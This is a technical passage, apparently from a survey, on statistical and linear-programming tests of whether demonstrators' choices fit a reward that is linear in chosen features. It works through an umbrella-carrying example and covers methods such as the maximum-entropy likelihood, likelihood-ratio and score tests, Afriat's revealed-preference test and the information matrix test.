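As before, dᵢ is the feature vector of the chosen action minus that of the alternative. To exclude zero weights, we again run the program once with w₂ = 1 and once with w₂ = −1, and keep the smaller total. For all four data sets, the total with w₂ = 1 is no larger than the total with w₂ = −1, and each day without the umbrella adds one unit of slack when w₂ = 1. The last two columns of the table show the results when the umbrella has a separate weight for each kind of weather.

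| Data set | Slack, rainy days | Slack, dry days | Total, one weight | Total, separate weights | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With one weight, A and D both need a total slack of 100, so the total doesn't distinguish them either. This is also the highest total possible, because any choice between two options that contradicts w agrees with −w, so either w or −w agrees with at least half of the record.

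The saving is more informative. Separate weights remove 60 of A's 100 units and none of D's. A new record from D would show some saving by luck, but only about 1 in 100 such records would show a saving of 16 or more, so a saving of 60 is strong evidence that the weather matters to A in a way that one weight can't express. C shows no saving, because slack depends only on which option the weights favour. A positive weight and a zero weight fit C's 50 dry days with the umbrella and 50 without it equally badly or equally well, depending on how ties are scored. To see that C's dry-day rate of 50 per cent is too low for someone with a rainy-day rate of 90 per cent, we need a test that models how often errors happen, such as a likelihood ratio.

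To get this saving, we also have to guess what is missing. Here we correctly guessed the weather. If we had instead split A's days into weekdays and weekends, the saving would have been close to zero.

### Reward compatibility

In the umbrella example every mistake costs the same. In longer tasks some mistakes are trivial and others ruinous, so it makes sense to weigh each by the reward it loses. If we add up these losses along the demonstrator's path, with later ones discounted, we get the gap between the best attainable value and the demonstrator's own. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* uses this gap to grade rewards:

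non-compatibility of r = (best attainable value under r) − (demonstrator's value under r)

The exact test accepts only rewards with a gap of zero. The paper's example is a person who likes a muffin (+1) slightly better than cake (+0.99), hates vegetable soup (−1), and therefore always eats the muffin. A reward that swaps the values of muffin and cake has a gap of 0.01. A reward of −1 for muffin and cake and +1 for soup has a gap of 2. The exact test rejects both, although the first is nearly right. However, a small gap doesn't guarantee that a reward is nearly right. A reward of +0.99 for muffin, −1 for cake and +1 for soup also has a gap of 0.01, because someone who always eats muffins doesn't show how cake compares with soup.

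A reward counts as compatible if the gap between the best attainable value and the demonstrator's value is at most a threshold Δ, which the designer can raise to allow for noisy demonstrations. At Δ = 0, only exactly feasible rewards pass. With H steps and rewards between −1 and 1, every reward passes at Δ = 2H. The paper's algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates the demonstrator's value from the demonstrations and explores the environment to estimate the best attainable value. If its estimate of the gap is accurate to within ε, it can misclassify only rewards whose true gap is within ε of Δ.

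For linear rewards, Theorem 5.1 bounds the number of demonstrations the algorithm needs by roughly H³d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The bound no longer depends on the number of states, because the algorithm only has to estimate the demonstrator's d feature expectations, not a policy in every state.

A and D have the same feature expectations, so every reward that is linear in these features gives them the same gap. With an umbrella weight of 1, the gap per day (the total slack divided by 200) is 0.1 for B, 0.3 for C, and 0.5 for both A and D. Adding the feature rain × umbrella separates A from D. Under a reward of +1 for carrying in rain and −1 for carrying when dry, A's gap is 0.2 and D's is still 0.5.

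The framework also classifies one reward at a time, while a test of the linear class has to search over every reward in the class. As in the exact program, the designer first has to exclude trivial rewards. The designer also has to fix the scale of the weights, because halving them all halves the gap.

### Declaring in advance how bad the demonstrator is

The threshold would mean more if it came from outside knowledge about the demonstrator's skill. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) consider a racing team that can watch a professional, a test driver and some young talents. They assume that the professional is optimal and that the team knows an upper bound on how far each of the others falls short. In their two-state example, the professional always takes one action and a weaker driver always takes another. The professional's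 choice shows that the first action has at least as much reward, but optimal choices never limit how large the difference can be. The bound ξ on the weaker driver's loss of reward limits the difference to at most ξ. A mistake can therefore reveal how strong a preference could be, provided the maximum loss is known.

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared bound εₖ, and a reward is feasible if it makes every demonstrator at most εₖ suboptimal. To check this with a linear program, write oₖ(s, a) for the share of discounted time that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. The program looks for rewards r(s, a), non-negative and adding up to 1, and numbers v(s) such that

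v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), for every state s and action a

(1 − γ) Σ p₀(s) v(s) − Σ r(s, a) oₖ(s, a) ≤ εₖ, for every demonstrator k

The first line forces v(s) to be at least the optimal value from s. The second requires this upper bound to exceed the demonstrator's value by no more than εₖ. If a reward satisfies the error bounds, its optimal values satisfy both lines when used as v, so the program excludes no such reward. The constraints are linear in the unknowns r and v because the two are never multiplied together. To test a linear reward, a designer would add the equations r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s), with a scale for the weights that suits the features.

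The theory makes a consistency assumption that the declared bounds do not exclude any reward in the target set, which contains the rewards that Kim and colleagues want to recover. A bound that is too loose still satisfies this assumption but leaves more rewards feasible, while one that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

As first written, the program always finds at least a constant reward, so the feasible set can be empty only if the designer has excluded constant rewards. One way to exclude them is to require the demonstrators to do better than some baseline policy. Kim and colleagues use improvement over a baseline as an objective for choosing among feasible rewards. If the baseline is a coin flip, B beats it by 0.4 a day with an umbrella weight of 1, but A and D can't beat it under any linear reward.

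Suppose we test A alone, with the umbrella weight fixed at 1 or −1 and a declared bound of 0.2 a day. A's gap is 0.5 with either sign, so the set is empty. The bound is correct, since A loses 0.2 a day under a preference of +1 in rain and −1 when dry, but the linear class doesn't contain that preference. If we declare 0.2 for D, the set is also empty, but only because we have overrated D. The two programs are identical, so telling the cases apart depends on how the designer arrived at 0.2.

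With several demonstrators, the test can also fail because they don't share a reward. If B almost always carries an umbrella and a neighbour almost never does, each fits some linear reward with a small gap, but no single reward satisfies both bounds. So if no reward satisfies every bound, at least one of the linear class, the declared bounds and the assumption of a shared reward must be wrong.

When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, starting with mild values and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. This is a reasonable way to find a usable reward, but it would be circular as a test of the linear class, because any demonstrations become feasible once the bounds are loose enough. The smallest bound that leaves a non-trivial reward is still worth reporting, since someone who knows the demonstrator can judge whether that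 bound is plausible.

A grid-world experiment by Kim and colleagues shows why one might prefer bounds to a model of random errors. Each demonstrator moved on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, knew how to use some of the portals, and ignored the rest. Kim and colleagues compared their linear program with a maximum-entropy method, which fits a Boltzmann-like model by likelihood. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced the shortfall from 0.428 to 0.002 with the linear program and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy. When each demonstrator knew a single, different portal, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the linear program but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy.

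In the second case, almost everyone consistently ignores any given portal. A likelihood method treats such a consistent mistake as a preference. A bound on suboptimality avoids this because it limits only the total reward lost to mistakes, not their pattern. However, the rewards in this experiment had a separate number for every state and action, so they could represent every preference. The results therefore concern how the methods handle mistakes, not whether they detect missing features.

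### Detecting utility maximisation in noisy records

None of these methods gives a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, but economists have one for a related problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies it to intercepted radar signals to test whether the radar is optimising anything.

The starting point is Afriat's theorem, about a consumer who faces prices pₖ on occasion k and spends a budget on the bundle of goods xₖ. Some strictly increasing utility function explains all N purchases exactly when there are numbers uₖ and mₖ > 0 with

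uₛ ≤ uₖ + mₖ pₖ · (xₛ − xₖ), for every pair of occasions k and s

We can read uₖ as the utility of the k-th purchase and mₖ as the value of an extra unit of money at that time. Suppose a shopper with a budget of 4 buys two pears when apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and two apples when the prices are swapped. Two apples would have cost only 2 on the first occasion, so the inequality requires them to have less utility than two pears. The second purchase requires the opposite, so no increasing utility explains both choices.

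If the features are the quantities of the goods, Afriat's theorem tests a much wider class than linear rewards. Someone with a linear utility spends everything on the good with the most weight per unit of price, unless goods tie. Suppose a shopper spends half the budget on apples and half on pears, both when a pear costs twice as much as an apple and when an apple costs twice as much as a pear. Under a linear utility, a pear would have to be worth two apples to explain the first choice, and an apple worth two pears to explain the second. No linear utility fits both choices, but a utility equal to apples times pears does. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) simulated one radar that maximised a product of this kind and another that maximised a plain sum, and both passed Afriat's test. Failing the test therefore counts against every increasing utility,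 including linear ones with positive weights, but passing it is no evidence for linearity.

For noisy data, Krishnamurthy assumes that the observer sees yₖ = xₖ + eₖ, where the errors eₖ have a known distribution. The test then has three steps:

1. Find T\*, the smallest T ≥ 0 for which uₛ ≤ uₖ + mₖ pₖ · (yₛ − yₖ) + mₖT has a solution. For a fixed T this is a linear program, so a search over T finds the minimum.
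2. Simulate the errors many times, and each time record M, the largest value of pₖ · (eₖ − eₛ) over all pairs of different occasions.
3. Reject utility maximisation if the simulated M reaches T\* in a fraction γ of cases or fewer.

If the agent maximises a utility, its true purchases xₖ satisfy Afriat's inequalities. Since xₖ = yₖ − eₖ, a perturbation of M is always enough to make the noisy purchases yₖ satisfy them too, so the smallest such perturbation, T\*, is at most M. The test can therefore reject a true maximiser only if M falls in the upper γ tail of its distribution, so the probability of a false alarm (a Type-I error) is at most γ.

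T\* ≤ M does not in general imply utility maximisation, although Krishnamurthy's theorem also claims this converse. Suppose a recording error adds three apples to the first purchase of the shopper who always buys the dearer fruit. The recorded bundles are then three apples with two pears, followed by two apples. They satisfy Afriat's inequalities, so T\* = 0 and M = 3, but the shopper's actual purchases are still inconsistent. The false-alarm bound doesn't need the converse. Without the converse, though, there is no bound on the probability of a Type-II error, which is passing an agent that doesn't maximise any utility function, so the test can have low power.

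This mistake was common in simulations by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. A radar divided its time among three targets over 20 periods, either by maximising a utility or at random. With little noise, the test distinguished the two kinds of radar easily. It could barely tell them apart when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the targets' manoeuvres, which play the role of prices, were chosen at random. The researchers then searched for manoeuvres that would expose a random radar. At a significance level of 0.05, the estimated Type-II error probability fell from 1 to about 0.2 over 200 rounds of this search. The equivalent in inverse reinforcement learning is to choose the situations in which one observes the demonstrator. For example, if one observes C only on rainy days, the test cannot detect that no linear reward fits C's choices.

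In the test's model, the agent chooses perfectly and the observer misreads the choice, with errors whose distribution the observer knows, so the test doesn't directly apply to human mistakes. We could set a limit on a person's contradictions this way only if we knew how often someone with a linear reward makes mistakes. If that were 10 per cent of days, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would put the limit at about 27 contradictions in 200 days. B would pass with 20, and A, C and D would fail.

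Krishnamurthy also describes indices for records that fail the exact test because of a few mistaken choices. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest fraction of the record that is consistent. The same idea applied to the linear umbrella reward gives 0.9 for B, 0.7 for C, and 0.5 for A and D. Computing the index for Afriat's test is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large records. The Afriat index measures how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear, and it is 0.5 for the shopper who buys the more expensive fruit. Both indices measure how close a record comes to passing, but neither gives the probability that a person with a correct model and ordinary slips would score so low.

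### How easily a random demonstrator passes

A pass is worth little if almost any record would have passed. One way to check is to ask how often a demonstrator who chooses at random would satisfy the constraints. Thomas Cover's counting formula from 1965 answers this for an idealised case. Take n vectors in k dimensions in general position, which means that any k of them are linearly independent (or all of them, if there are fewer than k). Flip a coin for each vector to decide whether to reverse it. The probability that some weights give all the resulting vectors a positive product is

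2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, k − 1)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1. With two features it is easy to see why. Each vector divides the plane of possible weights along a line through the origin, and n such lines make 2n sectors. All weights in one sector satisfy the same pattern of signs, so 2n of the 2ⁿ patterns have a solution.

With 10 features, random signs pass 10 constraints with probability 1, 20 constraints with probability 0.5, and 40 constraints with probability about 0.0005. A pass therefore tells a designer with 10 features nothing if there are only 10 independent constraints, and it is weak evidence if there are 20. Adding features makes a pass easier. For k features and a large number n of constraints, the course notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* approximate the probability as ½[1 + erf(k√(2/n) − √(n/2))],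 where erf is the error function. This gives 0.0008 for 10 features and 40 constraints.

Constraints from a decision process are not random in this sense. In the umbrella example, all the vectors point along the umbrella axis because nobody chooses the weather, so the two features count as one. With k = 1 and two majority constraints, the formula gives ½, which matches D's pass rate earlier.

The formula fails in the five-cell corridor. There are three constraints and one feature, the middle cell, so random signs would pass with probability ¼. But the person has eight possible policies, with two directions in each of the three inner cells, and checking them all shows that four pass with a non-zero weight if we drop ties. These four policies move towards the middle from both sides or away from it on both sides. Under each of them, the two directions out of the middle cell are equally good,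 which removes one of the three constraints.

This happens because the vectors d(s, a) depend on the policy itself. They measure what the demonstrator goes on to collect after each action, so changing the choice in one cell not only flips a sign but also changes the vectors in other cells. States that lead to similar futures produce similar vectors, and a state with several actions produces several constraints that share the chosen one. Simulation gives a safer estimate of the pass rate. The designer draws random policies in the actual decision process, recomputes the vectors for each policy and counts how many pass, using the same slack or bound as in the real test.

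Even a test that rejects random demonstrators can pass people whose preferences depend on a missing feature, because they mostly behave sensibly. Suppose someone never errs and carries an umbrella every day except when it is very windy, which happens one day in 50. A 40-day record has a 45 per cent chance (0.98⁴⁰) of containing no very windy day, in which case it passes with a positive weight on carrying the umbrella. Someone who decided by coin flip would pass the same 40 constraints in fewer than one in 500 billion records.

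## Statistical tests of how well a linear reward fits

Slack measures how far a record contradicts a set of weights, but not whether the contradictions occur about as often as expected from the demonstrator's errors. A statistical test starts from a model of those errors that assigns a probability to every possible record. The designer finds the weights that make the actual record most likely, then checks whether a more flexible model makes it so much more likely that chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. If the error model is right and there is enough data, the designer can choose in advance how often the test will wrongly reject a linear reward.

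### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from feature matching, as Abbeel and Ng do. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average features as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread. Write f(τ) for the feature totals along a path τ, and f̄ for their average over the demonstrations. The problem is then

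maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ P(τ) = 1

Give each feature a multiplier wᵢ and the last constraint a multiplier c. The derivative with respect to P(τ) is zero when −log P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + c = 0, so

P(τ | w) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(τ)) over all paths

The exponent is the path's total reward under a linear reward with weights w. The rationality parameter β only scales w, so we can set it to 1.

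We can also take this formula as given and look for the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. The average log-likelihood per path and its gradient are

L(w) = w · f̄ − log Z(w)

∇L(w) = f̄ − Σ P(τ | w) f(τ)

The gradient is the observed feature totals minus the totals that the model expects. Because L is concave, it is highest where the gradient is zero, and there the two agree. (If someone carries an umbrella every single day, no finite weight achieves this, and the fitted weight grows without limit.)

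The fitting procedure forces the match whatever the demonstrator's true reward is, so the match is not evidence that the reward is linear in the features. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted by ordinary regression, the residuals average zero even if the true relationship is curved. To find a misfit, the designer has to check quantities that the procedure did not fit.

The formula above is for environments without chance. For random ones, Ziebart and colleagues multiply it by the transition probabilities, as an approximation. Rawat and Rust explain that this version is biased towards risk-seeking, since it treats lucky transitions partly as if the person had chosen them. A version from 2010 counts only the randomness of the choices, and leads to the policy

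π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Rawat and Rust give the gradient of its likelihood as the difference between observed and expected discounted features. When γ is below 1, this formula requires weighting the choice at time t by γᵗ. The ordinary likelihood weights all choices equally, so maximizing it matches slightly different sums, but it still gives one equation per feature.

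This policy differs from the Boltzmann demonstrator's, whose Q\* assumes optimal choices from the next step on. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. Maximum entropy gives each route probability 1/3. A Boltzmann demonstrator first chooses between the shared road and the third route, which have equal Q\*, so the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the three routes also have the same features, no weights can remove the discrepancy. On 300 trips by a Boltzmann demonstrator, a maximum-entropy test would typically produce a statistic of about 35. A statistic of 6 is enough to reject, so the test would reject a linear reward even though the reward is linear. In the umbrella example, future value cancels out of the choice probabilities, so the two models agree.

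### Comparing the linear reward with a saturated policy model

The umbrella model predicts the same carrying rate p for every day, and the first-order condition sets 200p equal to the number of days the person carried an umbrella. A and D each carried one on 100 days, so p is 0.5 and the umbrella weight is 0 for both. B carried one on 180 days, so p is 0.9 and the weight is 2.20.

A saturated policy model estimates the rate in rain and the rate on dry days separately and assumes no reward. The likelihood-ratio statistic compares the two models:

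LR = 2 × (log-likelihood of the saturated model − log-likelihood of the linear model)

If the linear model is correct and the record is long, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the difference in the number of free parameters between the two models, here 2 − 1 = 1. LR then exceeds 3.84 in only about 5 per cent of records.

| Data set | Umbrella weight | Log-likelihood, linear | Log-likelihood, saturated | LR |
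|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −138.6 | −100.1 | 77.1 |
| B | 2.20 | −65.0 | −65.0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −138.6 | −138.6 | 0 |

For A, the linear model's log-likelihood is 200 ln 0.5, and the saturated model's is 2 × (80 ln 0.8 + 20 ln 0.2). The test statistic is twice the difference, or 77.1. If A's reward were linear and the error assumption correct, a statistic at least this large would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

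The linear model again fails to separate A from D. A designer who fixed the weight at 1 and estimated the rationality parameter would get β = 0 for both and might conclude that neither cares about umbrellas. The log-likelihood is also the same for both, at −138.6. Only the comparison with the saturated model shows that A's choices become much easier to predict once the model can use the weather, while D's remain hard to predict with any model.

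The zeros for B and D come from the round numbers in the example. New records from B would have slightly different rates in rain and on dry days, and an average LR of about 1. For someone like A, the test rejects the linear reward about 80 per cent of the time with only 10 rainy and 10 dry days. It also rejects the linear reward for C, with LR = 40.7, although attention that varies with the weather would explain C's record equally well.

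### Testing for a particular missing feature

The score test requires fitting only the linear model. Suppose the designer suspects that the feature rain × umbrella is missing. Its total in a record is the number of rainy days with an umbrella. The score is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the new weight, evaluated at the fitted linear model. Like every gradient here, it equals the observed total minus the expected total. For A, it is 80 − 50 = 30.

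To judge whether 30 is large, we need the variance of this difference. With p = 0.5, the count on 100 rainy days has a variance of 25. But the model took its carrying rate from the same record, so part of any excess in rain has already raised the prediction. This removes half of the variance and leaves 12.5. The statistic is

30² / 12.5 = 72

which we again compare with 3.84. It is close to the likelihood ratio of 77.1, as expected, because the two tests agree in large samples when the misfit is small. For B and D the score is 0.

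In a sequential problem, Ziebart and colleagues' fitting algorithm already computes what the designer needs to find the expected total of the suspected feature. A backward pass from the end of the path finds the action probabilities, and a forward pass from the start finds the expected number of visits to each state under the model. The designer multiplies each state's expected visits by the feature's value there, adds the products, and compares the sum with the feature's total in the demonstrations. Any feature total outside the original list can serve as a test this way once the designer has worked out its variance.

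Each test takes little compute, so a designer may want to try many features. With 20 irrelevant and independent candidates, the chance that at least one passes the 5 per cent threshold is 64 per cent. Testing each at 0.25 per cent lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. Neither a significant score nor a certificate of failure shows that the designer has found the right feature.

### Nested classes of reward

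In the umbrella example, the saturated model adds one number, and we know what it means. In a sequential problem, the saturated model may add thousands, and a large likelihood ratio could have many causes. We can narrow down the causes by comparing a series of classes, each containing the one before. In the table, n is the number of states, m the number of actions and k the number of features. The last column is for a walker on a grid of 100 cells who can try to move in four directions from every cell, stays put when walking into the outer wall, and has a reward with 10 features.

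| Class | Free numbers that affect choices | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Linear state reward | at most k | 10 |
| Any state reward | at most n − 1 | 99 |
| Any reward for state-action pairs | n(m − 1) | 300 |
| Any Markov policy | n(m − 1) | 300 |

The degrees of freedom for each comparison are the difference between successive rows, which gives 89, 201 and 0 for the grid. Features that add up to a constant, such as one indicator for each region, reduce the first number by one.

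The last two classes are the same in practice, so no test can choose between them. A reward for every state-action pair has nm numbers, but n of them don't affect choices. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, state which rewards give the same maximum-entropy policy. They are exactly those that differ by

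c(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) c(s′)

for some function c, which has one free number per state. This leaves n(m − 1), as many as the policy has. Economists often remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even though the model fits perfectly.

This class also becomes testable with a second environment. Rawat and Rust report a theorem from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) that an agent's choices in two environments determine its reward up to a constant, if the environments' transition probabilities differ sufficiently. For the grid, two environments give 600 policy numbers, but a single reward has only 399 that matter, which leaves 201 constraints that the data could violate. The test assumes that the person's preferences stay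 the same when the environment changes.

The class of all state rewards already includes every function of the state, so if it fits badly compared with the class of all Markov policies, adding state features won't help. The walker may dislike an action itself, such as turning left, or the error model or the transition probabilities may be wrong. These faults would also distort the comparison between linear rewards and all state rewards, so it makes sense to check for them first.

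All of these models are Markov, so they can't reveal a preference that depends on history. To test for such a preference, the designer can let the action probabilities also depend on the previous state and compare this larger policy model with the ordinary one.

### Why the dynamics and the discount factor matter

If a linear reward fits worse than the best state reward, a missing feature is the obvious suspect, but a wrong discount factor has the same effect. To see this, take the maximum-entropy policy for a state reward. As in the exact test, R(s) cancels, and the log-odds between two actions a and b are

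log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] V(s′)

For any numbers V, we can choose the rewards R(s) so that V is the resulting value function. The class of all state rewards is therefore an ordinary logit model with the values V as its coefficients. The discount factor only rescales these coefficients, so the class fits equally well for any positive γ. The fit of a linear reward, however, can depend on γ. If the person's reward is linear but the designer uses the wrong γ, the best state reward still fits perfectly, but the best linear reward may not.

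For example, suppose the only feature is the number of coins a person receives, with a weight of 2, and the person's discount factor is 0.5. They are indifferent between one coin now and two coins a step later, and they choose two coins now over one coin now with probability 0.88. A designer who assumes γ = 0.9 expects them to prefer two coins later to one coin now, 80 per cent as strongly as they prefer two coins now to one coin now. If the person faces each choice 100 times and chooses at exactly these rates, LR is 28.9 on one degree of freedom. The test rejects the linear reward even though the person's reward is linear, because the assumed discount factor is wrong.

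Confusing the Boltzmann demonstrator with the maximum-entropy model has the same effect. The Boltzmann log-odds have the same form, with the optimal values V\* in place of V, so an unrestricted state reward can account for the difference. In the three-route example, it would give the third route a higher reward. Rejecting the linear class in favour of an unrestricted state reward is therefore evidence against the features, the discount factor and this part of the error model jointly.

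Designers usually treat the discount factor γ as known, as do van der Laan and colleagues, because identifying it from choices requires further assumptions. Estimating γ along with the weights would use up one degree of freedom. The coin example has only one, so the fit would be perfect and there would be nothing left to test.

The transition probabilities raise a similar problem, because a person's choices depend on the probabilities they believe. Economists commonly assume "rational expectations", meaning that beliefs equal the true probabilities, and Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. If a walker avoids a bridge because they wrongly believe it is closed, anyone modeling the walker with the true probabilities would have to attribute the detour to a dislike of something near the bridge.

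### What the economists' methods add

Rawat and Rust compare inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, a branch of economics. Dynamic discrete choice uses the same choice probabilities as the 2010 maximum-entropy model, so its methods for estimation and testing can be used here too. The straightforward method, the nested fixed point algorithm, solves the person's whole decision problem for every trial value of the weights. This is slow for large problems, especially if the designer repeats the fit on hundreds of simulated records.

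For linear rewards, a method that Hotz and Miller published in 1993 is faster:

1. Estimate the action probabilities in each state directly from the record.
2. Use them to calculate, for each state and action, the discounted features the person can expect from then on, and a correction for the randomness of later choices.
3. Fit an ordinary logit model, with the expected features as explanatory variables and the correction as a fixed term.

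The first step fits the saturated policy model, so the procedure provides both models being compared, and the third step turns the sequential problem into a one-step choice. But errors in the estimated action probabilities carry over into the weights. Aguirregabiria and Mira showed that the steps can be repeated, each time using the action probabilities implied by the latest weights, and that if this process converges, it gives the same weights as maximum likelihood. Iterating seems safer for a likelihood-ratio test, because the chi-squared approximation assumes weights that maximise the likelihood.

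Rawat and Rust also describe two restrictive assumptions behind these formulas. The unobserved influences on a choice must follow the extreme value distribution, and they must be independent from one period to the next. The second assumption is doubtful for people, since a sore shoulder can affect choices for a week. Suppose the weather and B's lapses both come in spells of five days. Then 200 days contain only 40 independent observations, LR is about five times too large, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to about 38 per cent. The designer can avoid this by treating each spell as one observation.

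### When most states appear only once

The chi-squared approximation for a saturated model needs several visits to each state. Suppose B, A and D also record the temperature and wind so precisely that no two of their 200 days are alike. A saturated model then has 200 numbers and predicts each choice perfectly, with a log-likelihood of 0. The LR is therefore −2 times the linear model's log-likelihood, which is 130.0 for B and 277.3 for both A and D. With 199 degrees of freedom, the 5 per cent threshold is about 233. B passes easily, but A and D both fail with the same LR, so the test no longer distinguishes them even though D's reward is linear.

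The other classical statistic, Pearson's, sums the squared difference between each choice (1 or 0) and its predicted probability p, divided by p(1 − p). Here the model predicts the same rate for every day and takes that rate from the data, so the statistic is exactly 200 for any record that contains both choices, and everyone passes.

Ebrahim's M.Sc. thesis on this problem, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), compares about 30 tests in simulations. The more successful ones include corrected versions of Pearson's statistic, tests that smooth the residuals, and a calibration test, which checks whether, for example, events predicted with 70 per cent probability happen 70 per cent of the time. Ebrahim recommends combining several tests with a visual check of calibration.

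But a calibration test would not detect that the linear model fits A badly. The model predicts 50 per cent for every day, and A carried the umbrella on 50 per cent of days, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated. Finding the problem requires grouping the days by something in the state, such as the weather, rather than by the model's prediction. The score test for rain × umbrella does this, and its value for A is still 72 when every day is unique, because the test adds only one parameter to the linear model.

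### The information matrix test

Saturated models are often infeasible for road networks. *A Misspecification Test for Logit Based Route Choice Models* (Mai, Frejinger and Bastin, 2014) studies 1,832 GPS-recorded car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, on a network with 7,459 road links and 21,452 link-to-link transitions. The best next link depends on the driver's destination, and the trips have 466 destinations, so a saturated policy model would have about 6.5 million free parameters to estimate from roughly 37,000 link choices.

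Mai and colleagues used the information matrix test, which Halbert White proposed in 1982 and which needs no second model. It compares two measures of how much information the data contain about the weights. One is the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, and the other is how much the gradient varies from one observation to the next. If the model is correct, they are equal on average:

E[∇² log P] + E[∇ log P (∇ log P)ᵀ] = 0

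The test estimates both terms from the data and checks whether their sum is further from zero than chance allows.

The model is the recursive logit, in which a driver repeatedly chooses the next link. The product of the choice probabilities along a route equals the exponential of the route's total utility, divided by a normalising constant. This is Ziebart and colleagues' likelihood for a deterministic environment. The utility was linear in features such as travel time, left turns and U-turns. A second version added "link size", a feature that corrects for overlap between routes. Mai and colleagues also fitted two similar models in which the driver chooses among whole routes.

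They first simulated drivers with a linear reward. The test rejected none of the models on these trips, although the version with link size came close, with a p-value of 0.06. The p-value rose to 0.41 with ten times as many trips. On the real trips, the test rejected all four models. For the basic recursive logit, the statistic was 89.2 on 10 degrees of freedom. Adding link size greatly improved the fit, raising the average log-likelihood per trip from −3.441 to −3.300. Over 1,832 trips, this gives a likelihood ratio statistic of about 517 for one extra weight, but the test rejected the larger model just as firmly.

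Mai and colleagues stress that the test does not identify the source of the problem. Overlapping routes may share unobserved advantages, or features may be missing. Weights may also differ between people. *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models*, by Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana, follows Andrew Chesher's 1984 interpretation in treating the test as one for such differences. The Borlänge data pool many trips and contain no personal information about the drivers. If every driver had a linear reward but some minded left turns more than others, a single set of weights could fail the test.

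The test also can't be used on the umbrella example. Amengual and colleagues note that one can't compute it when the only explanatory variable is a constant, which is true of the linear umbrella model because its log-odds are the same every day. The test would compare the average of (y − p)², where y is 1 on days with an umbrella and 0 otherwise, with p(1 − p). These are always equal at the fitted rate, and for A both are 0.25.

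### Simulating records from the fitted model

The chi-squared approximation can also fail for the information matrix test. Amengual and colleagues simulated 10,000 records from correct models for each design and found that the test rejected these models too often at the usual thresholds, particularly with one common way of computing the statistic. A parametric bootstrap largely corrected this. It simulates records from the fitted model (99 in this study), refits the model to each, and recomputes the statistic. The designer then compares the statistic from the real data with the simulated ones instead of a chi-squared table.

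The same approach works for the likelihood ratio and for sequential demonstrations, although refitting takes time. It does not correct a wrong assumption about demonstrators' errors, because it simulates the demonstrators under that same assumption.

Simulation also lets the designer check quantities that have no formula, such as how often a walker turns back. Brathwaite (2018), in *Check yourself before you wreck yourself*, proposes graphical checks of this kind for models of single choices. The designer draws weights from their estimated sampling distribution, simulates everyone's choices with them, and repeats this many times, then plots where the real data fall among the simulated data.

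Whether a plot reveals a poor fit depends on the statistic plotted. Brathwaite's first example, the log-likelihood of a well-known model of which cars households choose, showed no lack of fit. Brathwaite explains that the log-likelihood often won't, because fitting has already made it as high as the model allows. For A, it can't reveal any lack of fit, because every choice has a fitted probability of 0.5 and so every simulated record has the same log-likelihood as A's own, −138.6. Plotting the total number of umbrella days would be just as uninformative, since the model has been fitted to match it.

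Brathwaite's more detailed plots show the choices for particular groups of observations or values of an explanatory variable. For A, the simulated number of umbrella days in rain centres on 50 with a standard deviation of about 6, so the observed 80 is almost five standard deviations above the centre. This is less than the 8.5 standard deviations from the score test because the simulation adds uncertainty about the carrying rate, while the score test adjusts for the rate having come from the same record.

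### How much the misfit matters

With enough data, even a trivial misfit becomes statistically significant, so a designer also needs to know its size. One measure is the error in the estimated difference in value between two policies when the reward is assumed to be linear. Measuring this error requires another estimate of the difference that doesn't make that assumption. According to van der Laan and colleagues, flexible methods usually provide such estimates without valid confidence intervals, while the classical economic methods provide intervals that can be wrong if the assumed form of the reward is wrong.

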